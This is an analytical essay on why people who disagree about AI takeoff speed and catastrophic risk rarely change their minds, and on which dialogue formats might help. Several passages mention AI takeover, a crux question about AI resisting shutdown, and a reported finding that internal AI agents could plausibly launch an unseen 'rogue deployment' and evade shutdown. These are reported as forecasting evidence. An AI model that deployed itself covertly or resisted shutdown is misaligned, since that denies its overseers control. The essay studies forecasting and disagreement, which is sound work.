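The study's question on world growth came closest to Christiano's own test. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, with answers from 15% to 75%. The sceptics' median was 2%, with answers from 0.1% to 11.2%. The two groups clearly disagreed about the economic effects of AI, since every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

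But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk. One of them reasoned that it would be encouraging if humanity had survived a year with extremely capable AI. Others took such growth as a sign of dangerous systems to come. This disagreement is why the question's VOD is negative, even though the concerned group learned more from it than from any other question.

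The same question would probably score far better if the main claim were about speed. Going by what Yudkowsky said in 2021, a year of 15% growth caused by AI should make even him think a slow takeoff more likely. VOI and VOD depend on both the crux question and the main claim, so a crux for one dispute may be useless in another. Organisers of an exchange on takeoff should therefore replace U with their own claim and ask for every conditional credence again.

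Some arguments do link takeoff speed to risk. When asked for the best sceptical argument, Stella, a concerned participant, wrote that most extinction stories require one AI to be much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, many similar systems would exist at once, and some of them would have reasons to stop any one from taking over. Two people who both accept this argument could treat takeoff speed as a crux for risk, though the study didn't test that.

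### How far to trust the scores

Eleven people on each side is a small sample, and a median can depend on a single person. When the organisers checked the scores for statistical uncertainty, many questions weren't reliably better than others. The scores of the concerned group's top few questions, including the METR question, were more robust. The exact 5% is less reliable than the general finding that no question came close to closing the gap.

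How participants were recruited matters more for some uses of the results than for others. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how much experts or forecasters disagree in general. People chosen for strong views may also be unusually unlikely to change their minds. But they are the sort of people who take part in public debates on AI, and someone organising a dialogue will mostly have to deal with people like them.

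The sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as the concerned participants, which makes it harder to say that both sides engaged equally. They also had extra reading on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with experts, so they heard more of the concerned group's case than the concerned group heard of theirs. More hours might have moved the concerned participants. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 points, or a quarter of a bit, after 80 hours, which is already far more time than any facilitator is likely to get.

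Question wording may have distorted the scores more than anything else. A participant who expects dangerous AI may read "AI resists being shut down" and picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic pictures a test that only technically meets the criteria. They would then report different updates on the same question, although they might react identically to the same event. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was confused by how several questions had been turned into specific criteria, and noted that one criterion would be much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware.

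Answers also changed with the time people spent. On the flash version of the question about AIs killing growing numbers of people, the median concerned participant would have gone up to 37%. On the longer version, which gave people an hour to think, the median was 17%, below where the group started. The median probability for the METR finding was 40% on the flash version and 25% on the longer one, though the wording barely differed. Organisers should use ten-minute forecasts to discard weak questions, but never to choose the final question.

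Participants gave credences only for a positive answer. The organisers calculated the credences for a negative answer with the same formula as in Alice's case, and dropped thirteen forecasts (2% of the total) as logically inconsistent. Participants could also have read the conditional question in two ways. If the government passes strict AI rules, the rules might lower the risk, but their passage might also mean that something alarming has happened. Most people seem to have counted both effects, so a high credence after "yes" doesn't mean they thought the event itself was harmful.

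People may also be bad at predicting how they will update. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates within two months because of the policy response to GPT-4. The scores measure how people expect to update, and nobody has yet compared those predictions with enough real updates to know how accurate they are.

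### The cruxes by late 2026

Most of the questions don't close until 2030. For the strongest one, the nearest evidence comes from METR itself, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in spring 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. This isn't yet a positive answer, because "plausibly" is weaker than a firm conclusion and the question also requires that models can acquire resources effectively and evade shutdown in the wild. But a sceptic who gave the question 1% in 2023 should now give it much more.

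The 2023 answers can be used to estimate how this would affect the main disagreement. Suppose both median participants now give the finding a 50% chance. The sceptic's credence in catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%, more than five times the 2023 figure. The concerned participant, who said 25% after a "yes" and 22.8% after a "no", moves to 23.9%. The gap between them falls from 8.4 to 5.8 bits, but only from 25 to 23 percentage points.

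Another question was whether AI would reach a set level of forecasting skill by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance at 33% and the median sceptic at 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of the best AI systems, though a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating them, and it predicts parity within about six months. Events have moved towards the concerned group's expectations on this question, but resolving it would do little to narrow the main dispute, because its VOD was only 0.74%.

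The 2022 tournament also has a large batch of questions due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Once these questions close, the institute can test again whether accuracy is related to views on long-run risk, this time with forecasts made five to eight years ahead.

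## Diagnose why participants did not move

In the 2023 study, eighty hours of work on AI risk moved the median sceptic by a quarter of a bit. An organiser who gets a result like that should find out why before trying another format, because some causes are faults in the exchange and others would remain however the exchange was run. Stubbornness alone is a poor explanation, since people who had thought about AI for years changed their forecasts a great deal in November 2026.

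### What moved forecasters in 2026

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts every few months with its reasons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August.

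On 10 November they changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would come before 2029.

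Their biggest reason was a METR report, published five days earlier, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. If a rival view had given the same event a 40% chance, the report would have multiplied the odds for that view by ten, which is 3.3 bits of evidence.

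Christiano has moved too. In early 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the companies don't slow down. If superintelligence arrived that soon, and world output soon doubled within a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by his own 2018 test, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

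Google's evidence points the other way. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found that AI research there had not sped up significantly from end to end, though AI had automated some parts of the work while humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the remark to the Financial Times.

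Both statements from Google can be true. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part five times faster. The whole project still takes 76% as long as before, which makes it about 1.3 times faster. AI would have contributed to every model, and a cautious report could still call the overall effect insignificant.

A single number from METR could surprise the AI Futures Project so much because the group had spent months building a model that gave that result a probability. Someone without a stated forecast could have fitted the same report into almost any view. The case therefore doesn't show that events persuade people and arguments don't. It also isn't a controlled comparison, since we hear mainly about the people who announce large changes.

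### The causes and their signs

Several of these causes can operate in the same exchange.

| Cause | What the organiser sees | Can another format help? |
|---|---|---|
| The views predict the same things until late | Nearly identical forecasts for the next few years | No, though better questions can |
| The parties weigh theory and past trends differently | Agreement on the data, but different extrapolations | A little |
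| They lack shared terms | Long exchanges about what a phrase means | Yes |
| They already knew each other's arguments | Each can write out the other's case in advance | Only with new facts or new people |
| Their reasons rest on experience they can't put into words | Strong confidence with few stated reasons | Possibly, if they work together |
| Reputation or group loyalty holds them in place | Private credences that differ from public ones | Partly |

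### The views predict the same things until late

You can check whether two people's near-term predictions are too similar to test their disagreement by asking both for probabilities on ten events in the next two years. If one says 20% where the other says 25%, the first expects the outcome to favor their view by only about 0.01 bits, so they would need about a hundred independent events like it to expect one bit of evidence. Yudkowsky gave this explanation in 2021, when he and Christiano couldn't find anything to bet on.

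Even METR's report gives little reason to favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, or the reverse. A doubling at one company looks like the first of the ever-quicker doublings that Christiano expects, but it also fits Yudkowsky's view, in which AI can speed up research a good deal before it crosses the threshold. The report changed forecasts of when AI would surpass human researchers much more than it could change anyone's view of how smoothly AI would progress.

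The timing of the next few doublings would be more informative, but an organiser may not want to wait for them. Revenue is a better subject in the meantime. On Christiano's view, sales should rise along with ability. Patel asked him in November why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Two people with opposite views on takeoff can argue about this kind of question before the takeoff is over.

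If participants' forecasts agree, changing how the conversation is run cannot create a difference between those forecasts. The organiser should change the questions or tell the participants that they have nothing to test yet.

### They weigh theory and past trends differently

The 2023 study attributed much of its participants' disagreement to different long-run expectations and worldviews. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by studying people who mostly never met. The version revised in September 2026 analyses the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke down each guest's reasoning about AI's risks and effects into premises, and a third merged their answers. The researchers then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find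 the premises where they split. They call a split a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other split.

The study compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. These disagreements had the following roots:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
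| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Facts made up more than a third of what people said but less than a fifth of what they disagreed about. If this is right, a session in which each side presents more facts about current AI will mostly cover points they already agree on.

One pair, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, disagreed about takeoff. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and modifying themselves. One root of their disagreement was whether AI's abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depended on it. Another was whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that nobody can recover from. LeCun relies on that history, while Yampolskiy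 argues that this case is different. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in much the same way in 2008.

The guests were speaking to an interviewer, and some of these disagreements might disappear after a minute's clarification if they spoke to each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they were checking what people said, not whether the models correctly identified why two of them disagree. The match with the 2023 study makes the result more credible.

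Trends don't settle the disagreement either, because people have to decide how to extend them. METR measures how long the coding tasks that AI can complete would take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how much this trend should speed up, and that their choices can lead to "vastly different predictions".

Suppose, for example, that the length doubles every four months. Ten doublings then take 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, because AI is helping to improve AI, ten doublings take about 26 months, and the curve goes to infinity by month 40. After three doublings the two forecasts differ by only about five weeks (12 months against 10.8), which noisy measurements could easily hide. Two people can therefore agree on every data point so far and still make very different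 forecasts for the fourth year, because they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own improvement.

The AI Futures Project's own methods also gave different results in November. Its extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028, although the same people made them from much the same evidence.

A format can reveal this difference by having both people write down how they extend the trend, but it can't settle which extension is right. Testing the two methods on older technologies may reduce their disagreement, though they would have to agree on which technologies count, and people in this debate have seldom managed that.

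### Reading the same evidence in opposite ways

A new fact can move two people further apart even when both reason perfectly well, though this can look like dishonesty. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows how the same observation can support opposite conclusions for people who hold different beliefs about some third matter.

Suppose Mira and Joel each think there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and they learn that AI companies' revenue growth has slowed. They agree on everything in this table.

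| | Chance of a slowdown if takeoff will be fast | Chance of a slowdown if it will be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue closely follows AI's ability | 20% | 40% |
| Revenue doesn't follow AI's ability | 60% | 30% |

If revenue follows ability, a slowdown in sales suggests that progress is stalling. If companies keep their best models for their own research, sales might slow just before a fast takeoff. Mira is 90% sure that revenue follows ability and Joel is only 10% sure, and neither thinks this depends on how fast the takeoff will be. Mira gives the slowdown a probability of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% if takeoff will be fast and 39% if it will be slow, so her credence in a fast takeoff falls to 38%. Joel gives it 56% and 31%, so his credence rises to 64%. They agreed about takeoff before the slowdown and are now 26 points apart.

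Readers can split in this way over the Google and Anthropic reports. Someone who thinks research depends on chips and human judgement can take Google's report as the normal case and Anthropic's as an overestimate, while someone who thinks AI will soon do the research itself can conclude that Anthropic is ahead and Google hasn't caught up.

Motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, produces the same pattern. In the classic experiment, described in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), 48 students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and criticized the other. Afterwards both sides reported that their original views had become stronger, though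 self-reported change is weaker evidence than a comparison of answers given before and after.

An organiser can often distinguish motivated reasoning from the Mira and Joel case by asking each person, before a result is known, what each outcome would mean. Mira can say in advance that slow revenue would lower her credence and fast revenue would raise it. Someone who would raise their credence after either outcome breaks the rules of probability. If the result is already known, the organiser can ask whether the person would have accepted the same study if it had found the opposite. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that instructions of this kind reduced the bias much more than asking people to be fair and impartial.

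Format helps in both cases, but in different ways. People who reason like Mira and Joel should switch from takeoff to whether revenue follows ability, a smaller question with more data. Motivated reasoners need to commit themselves before the evidence arrives.

### They lack shared terms

Yudkowsky complained in the 2021 logs that Christiano thought in a different language. Differences in language are the easiest cause for facilitators to treat, but they may be one of the least important. The podcast study's figures imply that only about 4% of root disagreements about existential risk were over definitions. But speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so some differences of meaning could have gone unnoticed.

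Koçak and colleagues asked whether one person could hold both conclusions without contradicting themselves. In the debate about AI's effect on human relationships, only 26% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the debate about existential risk. A facilitator can ask the same question in a live session once both sides have written down their main claims. If one person could hold both claims, the session should start with a discussion of what the words mean.

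Several terms in use in late 2026 mean different things to different people. Kavukcuoglu's "recursive self-improvement" means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Yudkowsky uses the idea for a self-sustaining chain of improvements, which is a much stronger claim. In his lecture, Christiano defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are powerless to stop them. That is broader than the catastrophe in the 2023 study, which required extinction or a lasting collapse, so his 10% for a takeover can't be compared directly with that study's credences.

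People can still disagree about whether a precisely defined threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought, based on METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed it. This disagreement is far smaller than most in the takeoff debate, and the two sides could settle it by comparing figures.

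### They already knew each other's arguments

An argument you have heard before shouldn't move you again. To check whether this is why participants did not move, facilitators can ask each person to write down the other side's best arguments before the exchange, then see which ones are missing.

A public event at Harvard shows how prior knowledge might affect whether people change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience on 11 March. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly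 bad if AI companies faced little restraint. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

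All the groups started with similar estimates, so having further to go doesn't explain why newcomers moved more. The steady decline from one row to the next is what you'd expect if only new arguments move people.

The result for experts is much less certain. Only two of the ten changed their answer. If each had the same 22% chance of raising an estimate as people in the row above, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The study also had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The newcomers also heard mostly one side. Their movement towards Soares's view shows that the talk persuaded them, but an equally good talk by an optimist might have moved them the other way.

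This makes the choice of participants very important for an organiser. A dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly gives each of them arguments he has already rejected, though they may be new to the audience. A different format can help two experts only if it brings in information that one of them lacks, such as unpublished results or the findings of an investigation like METR's.

### A contrast case where the facts are settled

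New facts can change even firmly held views. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. Each person rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round chat in which GPT-4o tried to talk them out of the belief with facts and evidence.

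Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The study's percentages imply that confidence in the conspiracy group fell from about 85 to about 75. If those ratings are treated as probabilities, the shift is 0.9 bits, more than three times the median sceptic's shift over 80 hours in 2023. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, and it excluded people who started below 50, so some of the drop may have occurred because high ratings tend to fall when people answer again.

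The chatbot had a large advantage over anyone in the takeoff debate, because investigators, scientists and historians had already established the facts it needed, and few of the people it talked to knew them. LeCun and Yampolskiy have no such body of evidence to draw on. People who disagree about AI risk agree on most current facts, so a chatbot that recited those facts would probably achieve little. A chatbot might still persuade newcomers to expect a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on which it was told to argue for.

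The average conspiracy believer was still about 75% confident after talking with the chatbot, even though the facts supported the chatbot. An organiser who expects two takeoff experts to agree after an afternoon's discussion is expecting a much larger change.

### Tacit experience does not transfer

People who have worked in a field for years often have a sense, which they can't fully explain, of which problems are hard and which will soon be solved. If this is why they disagree, they will sound very confident but offer few reasons, and when asked for more, they will give examples that don't seem to justify their confidence.

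Some forecasts rest on impressions that other people can't check, and the AI Futures Project provides an unusually clear example. Kokotajlo had estimated that AI must reliably handle tasks that take people three years before it can replace software engineers. In April he lowered this to one year because, he and his colleagues said, the new model Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. The change removes 1.6 doublings of task length, which brings the date forward by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. Readers who have used the model heavily may find this reasonable, but others have to take his word for it.

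Experience can also mislead people. Christiano overestimated how hard the Mathematical Olympiad would be for AI because of his time as a contestant. So it would be a mistake to defer automatically to the more experienced person.

There is little evidence that tacit experience is a major cause. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions on the podcast rested on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated but almost none of their forecasts. This is consistent with people stating their forecasts but leaving out much of the reasoning behind them. But an unstated premise isn't necessarily one the speaker couldn't state. Patient questions will bring out premises that people just didn't bother to state, and double crux is quite good at this.

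When someone really can't put their experience into words, the obvious remedy is to give the other person the same experience. The two could spend a week using the same AI model on the same research problem, each predicting beforehand how far it will get. Nobody seems to have tried this in a takeoff dialogue. It should work better for disagreements about what current AI can do than for disagreements about 2035, which neither person has experienced.

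### Reputation and group loyalty

Public figures can lose followers, colleagues and sometimes funding if they change their minds. You can test for this pressure by asking participants for their credences privately and comparing them with what they say in public. Christiano's one-in-three credence in a fast takeoff shows that a debater's role can hide real uncertainty.

In the 2023 study, each group expected to learn most from cruxes in which people like its own members changed their minds. This pattern suggests loyalty but doesn't prove it, because a person who thinks alignment researchers understand AI best has good reason to take notice when those researchers change their minds.

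The chatbot experiment found no evidence that fear of losing face affects whether people change their minds. Admitting doubt to a machine in private should be easier than admitting it to a person, so Boissin and colleagues told half the participants that they were talking to an expert and half that they were talking to an AI. The two groups changed their minds by about the same amount. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected a machine, but leaving them out made no difference. However, the participants were anonymous and had nothing to lose under either label, unlike somebody with thousands of readers and a published position.

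The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts in 2026 show that reputation doesn't always stop people from changing their minds. The project published forecasts at regular intervals and said it would update in both directions, so readers expected changes. Its November revision also moved back towards the date in the title of its most famous work, which must have been easier than moving away from it. Christiano's warnings are a harder test, because he has long been the best-known defender of the smoother view. When he gave them, Patel introduced him as a new member of OpenAI's board speaking as a private citizen. The warnings were probably not convenient for the company.

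Koçak and colleagues worry that arguments about AI that now concern causes and forecasts could become conflicts over identity. Their evidence doesn't show this happening, but if it did happen, every other obstacle on the list would be harder to address. Privacy helps with reputation but much less with loyalty, because someone who changes their mind in private still has to go back to the same colleagues. If several members of a group give their forecasts at the same time, as the AI Futures Project does, no one has to be the first to depart from the group's view.

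## Choose a format that fits the purpose

An organiser who knows why participants didn't change their minds can look for a format that addresses the reason. No controlled trial has shown that one format works better than another for people who disagree about takeoff, so most of the evidence is single cases and participants' own accounts. The formats that improved on the 2021 chat logs mostly produced clearer questions or a list of shared beliefs. The best reports of opponents moving closer together come from psychology experiments.

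The table roughly rates how well seven formats serve each of the four aims. It leaves out bets, which test a disagreement but do little to explain it.

| Format | Smaller gap in credences | Mutual understanding | A test both accept | Use to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration on an experiment | Sometimes | Usually good | Yes | A paper with cautious claims |
| The same, with a language model organising the dispute | Yes, in one case | Not measured | Yes | A published paper |
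| Moderated written dialogue | No sign at the time | Good | Partly | Good, if it has a summary |
| Short exchange in a magazine | No sign | Good | Several, mostly for one side | Very good |
| Joint statement of common ground | Not the aim | Good | No | Very good, but it dates |
| Repeated expert panel | Not the aim | Poor | Many | Good |
| Shared model with separate settings | Only on the settings | Good | Sometimes | Good for technical readers |

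### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, promoted adversarial collaboration for two decades without expecting it to change minds. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traces his doubts to a disagreement about 40 years ago with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect together and had different theories of how attention contributed to it. He would design an experiment, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory within minutes. He did the same when she designed tests of his theory. He joked that an unwelcome result is worth 15 extra IQ points. They needed eight more years to publish a paper, and neither changed their mind.

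Kahneman's explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before the experiment, Treisman could save her theory only by thinking of an extra assumption. That was hard, so she conceded for the time being. Once she knew the result, she could work backwards from it, which was much easier. Kahneman thinks people do this in good faith.

Asking debaters to say in advance what each result would mean may not bind them, as it didn't bind Treisman. It still helps readers, who can compare what people said before and after. Before the answer is known, an organiser can also ask each person to imagine that it has gone against them and write down their best explanation. If the explanation is good, the question deserved less weight than they gave it. Nobody seems to have tested this on takeoff questions, but it takes about ten minutes.

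Kahneman's later projects were messier than he had hoped. He had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, while Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people mostly regret things they never did. Their joint experiment showed that both sides were partly wrong. His project with Ralph Hertwig, a student of one of his fiercest critics, was harder and sometimes unpleasant, and the two needed an arbiter they both trusted, Barbara Mellers. The protocol the three of them published afterwards requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side can then propose another experiment, and the arbiter keeps the records.

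In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. He came to see this as a strength of the method. Researchers tend to pick experiments that will favour their own theory, usually without noticing, whereas an opponent looks for experiments that the theory will fail.

Kahneman's favourite collaboration was with Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition as much as Kahneman distrusted it. They asked when intuition works instead of whether it works. After six or seven years they agreed on three conditions for trusting it, and they became close friends. Klein still enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman still enjoyed ones in which smug experts fail. People arguing about takeoff could likewise ask in which fields progress jumps instead of whether it jumps. Christiano was doing this in 2021 when he ranked areas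 of AI by how crowded they were.

Other researchers' experience is similar. In *Keep your enemies close*, Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argue that scholars choose definitions that protect their theories and avoid each other's strongest arguments, so contradictory claims survive for decades. They therefore recommend adversarial collaboration and want journals to build it into peer review.

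*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is a survey of 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported a change of belief, a quarter reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent's theory, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved enough. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Respondents were judging their own work, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

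Adversarial collaboration needs an experiment, and nobody can run one on takeoff. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, participants made forecasts instead. But opponents can run experiments on the claims their dispute depends on. Ines and Rolf, the invented pair who disagreed about whether AI can speed up research without more chips, could give AI agents a fixed amount of computing power and measure how much the agents improve a training algorithm. The two would have to agree on the task and the measure, and Rolf would probably insist on a task where small experiments are known to mislead.

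### Letting a language model organise the dispute

Mellers has since tried using AI for some of the arbiter's work in a dispute about minority salience, people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority where they live.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used language models to extract and organise the competing claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the two minorities matched. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

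This is the clearest convergence in any of these formats, but the language models may have had little to do with it. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, and two experiments were enough to answer the question. An organiser of a takeoff dialogue can still borrow the first part of the procedure and have a model turn a few hundred pages of past argument into a list of claims in minutes. Both participants should check the list. They may object to using a model built by one of the companies they are arguing about.

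### The 2023 dialogue on AI timelines

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, brought together the forecasters Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI) for a three-hour written conversation. *AI Timelines* gives their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs: 13 years for Cotra, four for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil.

The conversation was mainly about when powerful AI would arrive, but it kept returning to takeoff, especially how much AI would speed up AI research. Habryka facilitated, a job nobody had in 2021. He first collected everyone's numerical estimates and asked each person which of their beliefs the others would most dispute. He suggested possible cruxes, kept Cotra and Kokotajlo talking before he turned to Erdil, and twice stopped to summarise. All three approved the final summary.

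Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo found one good crux, which was whether AI can transfer skills to unfamiliar tasks. Their example was an AI that trains on several kinds of video game and then becomes decent at a completely new kind after about an hour's play. According to the summary, seeing this would bring Erdil's forecast closer to Cotra's and Cotra's closer to Kokotajlo's. It wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, because he didn't think AI needed this ability to speed up research.

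Cotra and Kokotajlo, by contrast, agreed on nearly every consideration but disagreed about how much weight to give each one. Cotra gave Kokotajlo's scenario a probability of about 25% and he gave it about 50%, a difference of 1.6 bits of evidence. She said it's easy to find that much evidence somewhere but hard to argue about whether it's really there.

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario and asked everyone what probability they would give to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to each stage.

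| Events so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger model can use a computer's screen and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A version of it works as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some games well at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions of people treat AI as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

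(At the sixth stage superintelligence arrives, so everyone says 100%.)

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 points to 60 over the first four stages, or from 4.0 bits to 4.4, and then disappears at the fifth. Erdil's 95% surprised Cotra, and Erdil explained that he had taken the fifth stage to mean that AI was running the whole company. If it was only doing the research, he said, he would be far below 95% and might not move at all. So their apparent agreement came from an ambiguous sentence, which nobody would have noticed without the numbers.

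The participants complained that the stages were too vague to judge, and Cotra was right to worry about this. In a comment under *AI Timelines* a few years later, Kokotajlo wrote that the world was roughly at the fourth stage, some months behind the scenario. Erdil had said he would be at 30% by then, but nobody had agreed on who would decide when a stage had arrived, or on requiring anyone to report back.

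Kokotajlo and Erdil found a sharper test over dinner afterwards, one that could count against either of them within a few years. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, and he had many ideas for experiments on AI. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to build most of them for him within four years, and Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15 years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil would move towards his view if it happened within four years, and he would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

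Cotra's forecast did shorten over the following year or so, but she credited events rather than the conversation. She had funded several tests of AI agents and expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it seemed on course to do so in one to one and a half. She had also expected to have a personal assistant good enough to book her flights, but didn't. She wrote that if both had happened, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. Like the AI Futures Project in 2026, she could be surprised because she had attached dates to her expectations.

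This is one case with no comparison group, which limits it as evidence that the format works. Readers praised the opening numbers and the summary, and a reviewer in early 2025 thought the main cruxes were still in dispute. The most useful finding came later, when Kokotajlo and others repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants told them that having to write out their own median scenario helped more than the discussion, so later sessions consisted mostly of writing.

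### One model, different settings

Cotra and Kokotajlo could quickly find where they differed because they shared a model. Davidson's takeoff model, which grew out of Cotra's work, splits the question of when AI will transform the world into two smaller ones: how much computing power this would take, and when somebody will have that much. Kokotajlo began with the setting they disagreed on, the computing power needed, which he thought was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra did.

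Erdil, by contrast, said that if Davidson's model was basically right, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he expected AI to take much longer. Adjusting the model's settings could not have resolved his disagreement with Cotra, which was about how far to trust the model.

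A shared model also lets a facilitator check people's arithmetic. Half of Cotra's 20% is 10%, yet Erdil gave 6% to AGI by 2027. A facilitator could have asked him about the difference, though his answers may be consistent, since he was only roughly agreeing with her and the questions were worded differently.

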